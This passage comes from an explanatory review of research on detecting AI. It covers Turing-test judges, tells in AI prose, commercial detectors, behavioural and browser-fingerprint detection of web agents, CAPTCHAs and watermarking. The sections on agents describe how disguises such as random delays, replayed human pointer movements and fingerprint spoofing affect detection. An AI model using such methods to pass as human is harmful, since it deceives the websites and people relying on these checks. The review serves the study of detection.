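However, two thirds of Li and colleagues' test recordings were artificial, and several of the models tended strongly to call recordings human, so their accuracy understated their ability to discriminate. GPT-4o's audio version was right only 41% of the time, but it judged 96% of the humans and 73% of the voice systems to be human. That gives a d' of about 1.2, not far below the human listeners' 1.5. With a stricter threshold, it would have scored much higher on those recordings. It failed on the scripted conversations, where it judged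 more than 99% of the artificial speakers to be human.

A model that Li and colleagues trained for the task did far better. It rated each recording on 18 traits, such as rhythm and emotional tone, and used those ratings to decide whether the speaker was human. It was right 96% of the time overall and 93% of the time on scripted speech, which was not in its training data. But that data included hundreds of recordings of the voice systems in the study, so the model may do worse with newer voices that lack those systems' flaws.

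Hager and colleagues tested AI judges on 557 pairs of text conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. The original interrogators were right in 55% of these pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, GPT-5.5 in 76%, and the commercial detector GPTZero in 89%. So it is no longer generally true that AI judges do worse than people.

The language models lost most of their advantage when the machine had a persona. Opus fell from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%, compared with 40% for the humans. GPTZero, which relies more on statistical patterns in wording, did about as well with personas as without. But it scored only 59% against ELIZA, which both language models recognised every time.

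These judges may be less accurate in practice. They were newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar output during training. They also compared witnesses in pairs, which someone with a single caller can't do. When GPTZero had to label each witness separately, its accuracy was 77%.

The same transcripts can also help make models more human-like. As a step towards this, *HAL* (2026) uses language models to extract cues from the transcripts that separate the humans from the machines. Hager and colleagues chose not to publish a detailed list of the cues that judges missed, because developers might tune their systems to the benchmark.

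### Imitating someone the judge knows

Wellyanto and colleagues first ran their imitation game without any AI. Interrogators had to tell a friend from a human impersonator, and they succeeded in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing. The rules excluded personal questions, such as what one friend had given another for a birthday, so the result measures only how well people recognise a friend's manner in text.

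The AI version ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now obsolete, and its results were also too few to distinguish from chance. It could search an archive of 434,085 messages and also had a personality test and a short autobiography. Each reply cost 3.9 cents. Wellyanto and colleagues did not tell the 20 participants that an AI was taking part. When asked afterwards, six said they had suspected it.

The friends noticed exaggeration more than errors. The system used too many of the author's favourite emojis, opened three messages with the same greeting and ignored an insult that he would have answered. The results are also hard to generalise because the system imitated only one person, who co-wrote the paper, and he had to keep up two conversations at once in the rounds where he competed with it.

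### Faces and video

Evidence on faces and video is older. *As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, combines 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy at telling fakes from real material was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The margins of error all include 50%, the score expected from guessing, but they are wide. For audio, the margin is 38% to 83%, so the average is a poor guide to how well people would detect any particular fake.

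Diel and colleagues also estimate that people recognise a fake as fake only 39% of the time. If half the items were genuine, that figure and the overall accuracy of 56% would imply that people accepted about 72% of the genuine ones. This corresponds to a d' of about 0.3 and a lenient threshold for accepting items as genuine. The calculation is rough because the two averages come from partly different sets of results. They last searched for papers in October 2024, so the fakes in those papers predate today's image and video generators. People would do equally well now only if they had improved as quickly as the generators.

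### Whether experience and training help

In the meta-analysis, accuracy averaged 65% when people had some form of help. That average covers training with feedback, support from AI tools, and "caricatures" that exaggerate a fake's flaws, so it doesn't show the effect of training alone.

Studies disagree on whether experience with AI helps people recognise it. Among Li and colleagues' listeners, those most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and those least familiar 64%. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of knowing about language models or using chatbots often, in either the short or the long games. The results may differ because the voice systems had similar flaws, which regular users would have heard before, whereas the persona used in the games removed the habits that people associate with chatbots.

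Shared background may help a little. The undergraduates, who could ask about local slang or where to eat on campus, identified the human in 31% of their games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, while Prolific participants did so in 24%. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts, offering money for correct answers, and giving people practice with feedback.

Practice without feedback could make people more confident without making them more accurate. In Wellyanto and colleagues' games between humans, players who chose wrongly were 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who chose correctly. The Finnish judges' trust in colloquial language shows that beliefs about AI can also go out of date, so a course that teaches today's tells would need regular revision.

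OpenAI, Google and other companies have released stronger models since these tests. In text, a suitable prompt had already brought d' to zero or below, so better models can hardly make unaided judgement less useful. In speech, people still had some ability to recognise AI, which better models could reduce. The voice systems in Li and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, and engineers can work on each of the flaws that revealed them as AI. Block's new voice model, for example, already addresses the awkward pauses that Li and colleagues had to edit out.

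## Tells in written style

Without help, people do little better than chance at recognising a well-prompted agent in a chat, but longer writing gives them more evidence. AI prose has recognisable habits that developers did not intend as signals, unlike watermarks, which they add deliberately and detect with a secret key. If these habits behave like the differences between mimics and what they imitate, they should last while they put few operators at a disadvantage and fade once readers act on them.

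### What the tells are and why training produces them

Some tells are single words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. One was the base model, trained only to predict text, and the other was trained further to be a helpful assistant. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's output and 51.4 times in the assistant's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

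Other tells are grammatical. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises work by Reinhart and colleagues, who found that assistant models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people, as in "The minister resigned, ending weeks of speculation." The models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations, which turn verbs or adjectives into nouns, as in "the implementation of the plan". The result sounds formal and impersonal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays and found that those written with AI had half as many pronouns as those people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives.

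AI prose also tends to vary less than human prose. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos et al., 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines. The journalists used a wider range of grammatical constructions than any of the models. Newer assistant models varied their grammar and vocabulary less than older base models did, partly because they used fewer specifics such as names, dates and measurements.

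Most of this style comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave both kinds of model the same human-written openings and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a commercial detector trained on human and AI text, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. So Pangram mainly detects the style of an assistant, and is much less able to detect machine-written text without that style.

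In one stage of this training, human raters compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. Juzek and Ward tested whether raters might be the source of the favoured words. They recruited 400 people from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in how many of these words they contained. Participants chose the version with more of them 52.4% of the time. That preference is too slight to notice in a single rater, but training can amplify it over a very large number of comparisons. The experiment shows that the preference exists but doesn't show that it caused Llama's word choices. Juzek and Ward also had to exclude almost half of the participants for careless or incomplete answers.

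Training for programming and mathematics may also influence style, because it rewards correct results whether or not the text is easy to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) suggests that this helps explain why frontier models use constructions that are grammatical but rare in human writing.

In all these cases the developer creates the tell, but the operator is harmed if a receiver refuses the text. A developer whose customers mostly want help with code or email has little reason to make its model's prose pass as human. We should therefore expect stylistic tells to last longer than they would if each operator trained its own model.

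### Which tells have faded

Scientific abstracts provide a direct test of the prediction. In March and April 2024, researchers pointed out that "delve", "intricate" and a few other words had become suspiciously common. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked these words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million arXiv papers and found that their use began to fall in April 2024. But "significant", another word ChatGPT favours, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. The paper that had named it also received much less attention.

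The release of GPT-4o could also explain the fall, but that model came out in May, after the decline had started. Geng and Trotta think authors more likely kept using AI but avoided or removed the words that would give them away. Those authors had the same reason to hide the tell as people who run agents that pose as humans.

Later models stopped favouring these words anyway. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts and suggest titles for them. The newer models had stopped using "delve" and "intricate", but several of them often put "via" and "beyond" in titles. From 2025, both words also became more common in the titles of real papers than expected from earlier trends. We would expect one set of tells to replace another in this way if each tell disappears only after people notice it.

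Tells that readers can't easily notice have lasted longer. Few people count participial clauses, and *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models still overused both these clauses and nominalizations in almost every kind of text it examined. This fits the prediction from mimicry, but these habits may also have lasted because they are harder to remove than a single word.

### Readers who know what to look for

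Some people can use these tells very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked freelancers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half to match the titles and subtitles of the human articles.

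In the first 60 articles, four readers who seldom or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. They could hardly tell the two apart (d' of about 0.1), yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used language models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged 4% (d' of about 3.2). When these five voted on all 300 articles, their vote was wrong only once, when they judged an AI article to be human.

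The five readers' vote was more reliable than their individual judgments because they paid attention to different things and so seldom misjudged the same articles. One reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro. Another relied heavily on words that ChatGPT uses often and did worse with articles by Claude, missing 20% of them and flagging 30% of the human articles in the same batch.

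| Type of clue | Share of the experts' explanations that mentioned it | What they said about AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Repeats certain words and phrases |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Follows set patterns, such as lists of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Contains almost no errors |
| Originality | 24% | Is safe, with few surprises or jokes |
| Quotations | 22% | Every speaker sounds alike |
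| Clarity | 20% | Explains too much |

The inexperienced readers used some of the same kinds of clue but misread them. They treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected humans to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines.

This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether experience with AI makes people better at recognising it. Some of the four poor judges used language models, but not for writing. Experience seems to help when people have worked closely with the kind of text they later judge. However, Russell and colleagues found their experts by testing one excellent reader and recruiting four more with similar backgrounds, so we can't assume every frequent user is as good. Each reader also received $2 per article, so a verdict from all five costs $10, which few receivers can pay.

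Admissions officers are probably closer to typical professional readers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five of them to rate up to 100 essays on how likely AI was to have written them. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.7.

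### Detectors and frontier models

Software now does better than most readers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested general-purpose AI models as detectors on 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words. The models received a simple instruction and one text, with no web access or special training. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, this is a d' of about 5.6.

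The low false-positive rates are somewhat uncertain. Gemini flagged one of 9,687 trustworthy human documents and Pangram flagged none, but with so few errors, Gemini's true rate could be as high as about 0.06%. One of the researchers also works for Pangram Labs, which gave the team free credits. Still, others have found similarly low rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a period used as a human baseline. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while a third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 4%.

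Results were weaker when a person supplied the ideas or a draft and AI produced the final wording. On a sample of 860 documents, the leading models correctly classified the wording as AI's in 77% to 81% of these cases. Part of the difficulty comes from the definition, because Desai and colleagues counted a text as AI prose even if AI had changed only a few words. This weakness matters less to someone trying to detect undisclosed agents than to a teacher, because an agent that composes its own messages produces fully AI text.

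Progress in AI has helped the receivers here. On the same sample, the accuracy of general-purpose models at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. A better language model can help both the mimic and the receiver, whereas nothing that improves a hoverfly's disguise also sharpens a bird's eyesight. Checking a document is also cheap, at about 3 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol and 38 cents with Pangram at standard prices.

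Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way to tell*, argued that detectors were unlikely to gain a lasting advantage, because they lag behind new models and operators can test their text on any public detector. So far, detectors have kept up with ordinary AI prose. Disguising the text lowers detection rates, but the three detectors Epoch AI tested still caught most disguised text.

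### Why the tells have survived the detectors

AI prose remains easy to detect even though good detectors have been available for years. The most likely explanation is that most people who use AI to write still lose little when it is detected. If so, these results only appear to contradict the prediction.

Isley and colleagues examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme that required applicants to write their own essays. In 2025, the detector GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants as having submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI. The programme itself did not use a detector, but in 2023 and 2024 each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points in total for a typical applicant who used AI. The estimate could be wrong if applicants who used AI were weaker in ways the data did not capture.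 Even if it is right, rejected applicants would not know that their essays had hurt their chances, so they would have no reason to write differently next time.

Web publishers may have no reason to hide that AI wrote their pages if those pages still attract citations. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a detector labelled 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June.

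The 97% detection rate therefore applies when few receivers act on the tell. It is weak evidence about what would happen if every website and employer refused text that a detector flagged. The history of "delve" suggests that the easiest tells would disappear first.

### Why long prose is easier than chat

Detectors can be nearly perfect on articles while people do no better than chance in live chat, partly because a chat contains so few words. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how detection depends on length. Suppose each token (a word or part of a word) gives a little evidence, with averages for human and AI text that lie δ standard deviations apart. If a detector averages the evidence from n tokens, chance variation shrinks and

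d' = δ√(rn)

where r, between 0 and 1, allows for the fact that neighbouring tokens partly repeat the same evidence. To catch a share s of AI texts with a false-positive rate of α, the detector needs d' to be at least z(1 − α) + z(s). Solving for n gives the minimum length:

n = [(z(1 − α) + z(s)) / δ]² / r

Janga and Zhan's simulation used δ = 0.25 and r = 0.54. With these values, catching 80% of AI texts takes about 300 tokens if the detector may wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and about 620 tokens if it may flag only 0.01%. The detector's sensitivity, d', is about 5 with 750 tokens but 0.8 with 20 tokens, which is about what a witness might type in a five-minute Turing test.

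Real detectors can do even worse on short passages than the formula implies. At a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars, the best of the three open detectors Janga and Zhan tested, caught 59% of 200-token AI passages but 10.5% of 10-token ones. Chicago Booth reported that commercial detectors also lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words. However, the specialised detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) caught more than 88% of AI-written scientific passages of under 100 words.

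Length alone doesn't explain the results for chat, because the Finnish judges who questioned ChatGPT for 30 to 100 minutes also did no better than chance. The formula suggests that more text helps only a receiver who can extract some evidence from each word. If δ is zero, d' stays at zero however long the conversation lasts, and if the receiver misreads the clues, δ is negative and more text makes the judgement worse. The persona that fooled most interrogators in the Turing test also wrote casually and in fragments, so it lacked the formality and tidy structure that reveal AI in an essay.

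### How many honest writers detectors accuse

A small false-positive rate can harm many people when a detector checks everyone. In the table's hypothetical case, 10,000 honest writers submit one text each, and the detector catches 97% of AI texts.

| False-positive rate | Honest writers accused | Share of accusations that are false, with 1,000 AI texts | Share that are false, with 100 AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
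| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 5% | 34% |
| 5% | 500 | 34% | 84% |

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest writers and AI texts are rare, most of the people it flags are innocent. The risk of a false accusation also grows with each text a person submits. If every applicant submits five essays and the errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.5% per essay means that about 250 of 10,000 honest applicants have at least one essay flagged. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on certain writers, so fewer people would be accused, but some would be accused repeatedly.

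All three rates are realistic. The best detectors have a false positive rate of about 0.01% on long English prose. Frontier models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of recent news articles that Pangram labelled human, though some of those flagged may have been AI-written. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* quotes the detection company Turnitin as saying that it tests to keep false positives under 1%, and that a result should start a conversation between teacher and student.

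Detectors are more likely to wrongly flag human writing when the text is short or in a less common language. In Janga and Zhan's tests, a threshold for the Binoculars detector that suited passages of 200 tokens wrongly flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that a detector for Kazakh flagged 26.9% of human texts cut to 50 words. Retraining the detector and setting thresholds for that length reduced this to 1.3%, but the detector then missed about a third of AI texts of the same length. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should give no verdict when a passage is too short.

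### What happens to human writing

Theory suggests that people might change their style to stay distinct from AI that imitates them, as in chase-away selection. The falling use of "delve" shows that some authors avoid words associated with AI. But many of these authors were probably editing AI output, so the decline is poor evidence that people who write unaided have changed their style. Avoiding such words would also distinguish people from AI only briefly, because newer models have dropped them too.

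Human writing could instead become more like AI's. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that 13% of the words it tracked in scientific papers had changed significantly in frequency, and attributed the stylistic part of this change to language model use. Those papers include text that AI wrote or edited, so the result doesn't show how much people have picked up AI's habits in their own writing. Gude and colleagues found little change in the variety of grammar or vocabulary in *New York Times* opening paragraphs between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that professional journalists, at least, do not yet write much more like AI.

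The evidence that suspicion harms human writers is stronger. Russell and colleagues' experts sometimes flagged human articles because they contained words such as "crucial". GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays that admissions officers thought were probably AI-written. Officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for essay quality and for whether AI had written the essay. An applicant whose own writing resembles AI text can therefore lose marks without being accused of using AI.

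People writing in a second language may be especially likely to be mistaken for AI. Earlier research found that several detectors wrongly flagged them more often than other writers. Isley and colleagues found no such difference for international applicants, so newer detectors may have reduced the problem, but human readers can still make the same mistake.

In May 2026, critics publicly accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Desai and colleagues report that *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for it. An investigation later cleared the author of misconduct.

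A distinctive personal style offers only limited protection against impersonation. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. The model rated 166 of the users as familiar and had also recognised them from their real comments. For 74 of these, it named the user as the author of at least one of its own imitations. No human readers judged the imitations, but the result suggests that people who have published a lot under one name have also given AI models a sample to copy.

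## Tells in how agents use websites

An AI agent that books a flight may write only a name and a date, which gives a detector of AI prose almost no text to analyze. But the agent still has to enter text, scroll and click, and the website can record how it does so. The receiver here is software, which can measure timing differences of a few thousandths of a second that a person would never notice.

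### What a website can record

A visitor's network address often shows whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre. The browser also reports details such as its version, the screen size, the time zone and the installed fonts, which together form a browser fingerprint. A small program on the page can record the timing of key presses, scrolling and pointer movements.

Simple bots often fail the first two checks because they run in data centres or only imitate a browser. Many AI agents pass because they run in an ordinary browser, on the user's computer and home connection. In *FP-Agent*'s experiments, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use all had the same browser fingerprint when they ran on a Mac. The fingerprint described the computer and did not show whether a person or an agent was using it.

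### Seven agents and 56 students

For that study, published in May 2026, researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum discussion. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students supplied 546 sessions on their own computers. The researchers described each session by 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions, then had it label each remaining session as human or as one of the seven agents.

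They scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of a group's sessions that it finds with the share of its identifications that are right. A perfect score is 1. The score was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone and 1.000 with both, which means no mistakes on about 1,400 agent sessions and 109 human ones.

The agents behaved very differently from people. People typed slowly and unevenly and moved the pointer continuously across the screen. The agents pasted their text or typed much faster and more evenly. They also scrolled in jumps, and their pointers jumped from one click to the next.

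With so few human sessions, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%. Even at that rate, and with as many as 0.26% of agents going undetected, d' would be about 4.6, far above the 1.5 that people achieved with recorded voices. In the earlier calculation, where operators add agents until adding more is no longer profitable, a website with that d' could still accept 93% of humans when an attempt cost only a thousandth of what a success earned.

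But this test was easier than telling agents from people on a real website. The classifier had probably been trained on other sessions from the same students it was tested on. The researchers ran the local agents on a few of their own machines, so the classifier could partly separate agents from students by recognising those machines. The students were also young and used computers in the usual way. Someone who fills in forms with a password manager or controls the pointer by voice may behave more like an agent, and a website that relied on these tells could lock that person out.

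The classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best performance, and most agents had finished their task by then. Adding the browser fingerprint reduced the time needed to about one minute.

The researchers also tested the free bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites. With both of its controls for AI bots switched on, it stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of known bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. The researchers' own classifier detected all seven, but the comparison favours it because it had trained on these agents and had to work on only one website. Cloudflare's paid products may do better than the free version.

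### New tasks, websites and software

A website will encounter agents doing tasks that its classifier was not trained on. To test this, *FP-Agent* trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. The classifier then did much worse using behaviour alone, but still scored at least 0.93 using behaviour and browser fingerprints together. The combined score may depend heavily on the researchers' own machines, which stayed the same across tasks. *FP-Agent* did not test the classifier on an agent left out of its training.

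Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, asked the narrower question of whether a website that already knows a visitor is an agent can identify the AI model controlling it. They gave 14 models tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, all through the same agent software, and recorded the order and timing of their actions. F1 was above 0.95 for the most recognisable models and averaged between 0.73 and 0.79 overall, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The table shows how both studies' classifiers performed when conditions changed.

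| Study | Familiar conditions | What changed | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FP-Agent*, behaviour only | 0.999 | New task | 0.63–0.80 |
| *FP-Agent*, behaviour and browser | 1.000 | New task | 0.93–0.97 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.73–0.79 | New tasks on the same website | 0.41–0.56 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.73–0.79 | Another website | 0.26–0.30 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, six models | 0.80–0.83 | Other agent software | 0.10–0.21 (guessing: 0.17) |

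A website that only needs to separate agents from humans may do better than these figures suggest, because F1 also falls when a classifier mistakes one agent for another. Still, the figures show that behavior that looks like a model's habit comes largely from the combination of model, software and website.

When Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained the classifier on sessions from both kinds of software, F1 recovered to between 0.74 and 0.81. Random delays between actions confused the original classifier, but one trained on delayed sessions did nearly as well as the original had without delays. Training took about three seconds, but collecting the sessions took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the commercial models. A receiver can therefore keep up with new agents only if it keeps paying for examples of them.

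### Combining several kinds of evidence

A website can also examine the technical messages a browser sends when it connects and requests a page. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined these messages with behaviour. They recorded 30 sessions from each of six agents and three conventional web crawlers (programs that follow links and copy pages), and one session from each of 30 people.

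| Evidence | Sessions identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Setup of the secure connection | 77% |
| Contents of page requests | 82% |
| Timing of page requests | 86% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| All four together | 100% |

The last two rows exclude the crawlers, which left no behaviour to record. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent almost identical technical messages and could be told apart reliably only by their behaviour. But the technical evidence arrives sooner. After three page requests, when visitors had done little on the page, the combined classifier's F1 was already above 0.6.

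There are several reasons to be cautious about the perfect scores. The test included only 30 people, so the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 12%. All of them used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the technical evidence may have identified the laptop as much as the people. Four of the six agents also skipped the last page in every session. Because the features included which pages a visitor had opened, the classifier could have recognised those four partly by a failure that depended on this particular set of pages. Kang and colleagues did not test new versions of the agents or agents that deliberately imitated people.

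### Old detectors and disguised agents

A detector trained to catch one kind of mimic can miss another. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to separate humans from conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by an AI agent. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. The agent behaved neither like a person nor like the simulated bots in the training data, but the detectors could only label each session as one or the other.

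When Choudhary and colleagues added agents as a third category alongside people and conventional bots, the new detectors caught every agent session. They never labelled a person as an agent, although they labelled about 1% of people as conventional bots. The people had been solving puzzles, while the agent had done ten tasks that were more varied, so the detectors might have been recognising the task rather than the agent. But they caught agents just as well without using the features that depended most on the task.

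The researchers then disguised the agent in increasingly elaborate ways, the last of which replayed pointer movements recorded from real people. The new detectors still caught every session. They detected traces of the standard software that many agents use to control a browser, which produces slightly different signals from a physical mouse and keyboard. The tell therefore has little to do with how an AI model thinks. The experiment didn't include agents that control a computer by other means, and Choudhary and colleagues expect that catching them would require different methods.

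### What happened to CAPTCHAs

Websites have long used puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep bots out, such as reading distorted text or picking out certain pictures. The method depends on the puzzles being easy for people and hard for machines, and that gap has mostly closed. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles, and it has stronger successors. Three other models solved fewer than 21%, so a CAPTCHA may still stop an operator who uses a weak model.

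Agents are somewhat easier to tell from people when a website also checks how a visitor solves the puzzle. On the eight puzzle types where Song and colleagues could also check the movements, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88% to 24%. The best model on this stricter test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 45% of the time. To use such a check, a website would also need to know how many real people fail it.

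Even strong models can fail CAPTCHAs. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case from an Anthropic security report in which one of the company's most powerful models delayed answering an odd-one-out puzzle until it expired. A single failure is weak evidence about how often models fail, and an operator can try again.

Changing a CAPTCHA's pictures may not help for long either. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes research on a solver that learns from use and solves 85.4% of puzzles across 16 types. In a simulated year-long contest, the puzzle maker altered its pictures every month to defeat the solver, and the solver recovered every time.

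### Why the tells in behaviour have lasted

Developers build agents to finish tasks, and moving the pointer like a person doesn't help an agent book a flight. If few websites turn agents away because of how they move the pointer, developers have little reason to remove these tells, just as selection for a closer resemblance is weak when predators already leave a poor mimic alone. Kang and colleagues cite research that found only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively blocked AI bots.

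The theory also predicts that agents will first lose the tells that receivers use most, just as a fly gains most by matching the traits its predators notice. There is some sign of this. *FP-Agent* cites research that found about a third of the popular websites that block crawlers checked browser fingerprints. Skyvern, one of the agents in *FP-Agent*, replaced parts of its fingerprint with fixed values, but its pointer still jumped from click to click. In Kang and colleagues' later study, Skyvern's page requests were the closest of any agent's to a person's. But its developers may have had other reasons for these choices.

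If more websites start blocking agents by their behaviour, the tells should fade fastest where a successful visit is worth most, such as when agents buy scarce concert tickets for resale. They should last longer where the operator has nothing to hide. Someone whose agent looks up train times has no reason to disguise it if the railway's website welcomes agents, and some agents already identify themselves with a cryptographic signature. But if a website blocks every agent it recognises, honest operators have a reason to disguise theirs too, as the Cloudflare comparison illustrates.

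The tells could also disappear suddenly. Many agents use the same software to control a browser, so one update could remove a tell from all of them at once.

### Evidence that the tells are fading

CAPTCHAs are the clearest case of a widely used test that stopped working, but selection by websites may not be the main reason they failed. General-purpose models became better at interpreting images for many other reasons, and that ability also let them solve the puzzles. A tell can therefore fade even if nobody tries to remove it.

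The evidence on movement and typing is less clear. In *FP-Agent*, none of the seven agents moved the pointer continuously, and the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic usually entered text without typing it. In Kang and colleagues' study, agents from both companies moved the pointer and typed one character at a time. A website therefore can't count on every agent having the tells that *FP-Agent* found. The two studies used different products, so the difference doesn't prove that agents became more human-like in the months between them. Kang and colleagues' classifier still recognised all of the agents from other features of their behaviour.

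Some developers now explicitly aim for human-like movement. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how well agents on mobile phones imitate people's touch movements, and calls such behaviour a "functional necessity for survival". We would expect this if phone apps were starting to turn agents away, but a benchmark doesn't show that agents in everyday use now move more like people.

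Deliberate disguise can already work, but the survey-taking agent that escaped detection in every test cost more than it earned. These tells may therefore protect websites that pay small rewards long after they stop protecting sites where a single success is worth hundreds of dollars.

### What the checks cost humans, and whom they help

A website has to record everyone's behaviour to detect agents by theirs, and the same data can identify individual people. Kang and colleagues cite research in which people lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a browsing session. A person who wants to prove only that they are human may therefore also reveal their identity.

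These checks don't help someone reading a chat message or listening to a caller, who receives only the finished words or sounds and no record of keystrokes or pointer movements. A dating site could monitor how its members type and warn the people they write to, but this would work only if agents used the site's own pages. It would also miss a fraudster who types in AI-written messages by hand.

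## Watermarks and provenance metadata

Tells in prose or pointer movements are by-products of how developers build agents, so an update can remove them. Developers can also mark AI output on purpose. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the output itself that a program can detect with a secret key. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. Either can be much more reliable than a tell, but only if the developer adds it.

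### How a secret key can choose words

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around the model then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI, found a way to make this pick depend on a secret key. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described the idea that November, and he later gave the exact rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). Treating each token as a word for simplicity, it works like this:

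1. The software combines the key with the last few words and computes a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The numbers look random to anyone without the key.
2. It raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that word.
3. It writes the word with the largest result.

Suppose a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "grey" a probability of 75% and "overcast" 25%. If r is 0.5 for "grey", the result for "grey" is 0.5^(1/0.75), or about 0.40. The result for "overcast" is r⁴, so the less likely word needs an r above about 0.79 to win.

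Averaged over all possible keys, the rule chooses each word with the same probability as it would have without a watermark. If r is uniformly random, −ln(r)/p follows an exponential distribution with rate p, and the word with the largest r^(1/p) has the smallest value of −ln(r)/p. When several exponential variables are independent, the probability that a given one is the smallest is proportional to its rate. The rule therefore chooses "grey" with a probability of exactly 75%.

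To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the model or the prompt. It computes r again for each word and adds up −ln(1 − r). A word with an r of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the total, and one with an r of 0.99 adds 4.6. Watermarked text contains more words with a high r than chance would produce, so its total is higher.

### How much text a detector needs

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) derives the average scores. Text written without the key averages 1 per word, with a variance of 1. When the model chooses between two equally likely words, the software picks the one with the larger r, and the average rises to 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With four equally likely words, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1. If only one word is possible, the average stays at 1, so that word provides no evidence.

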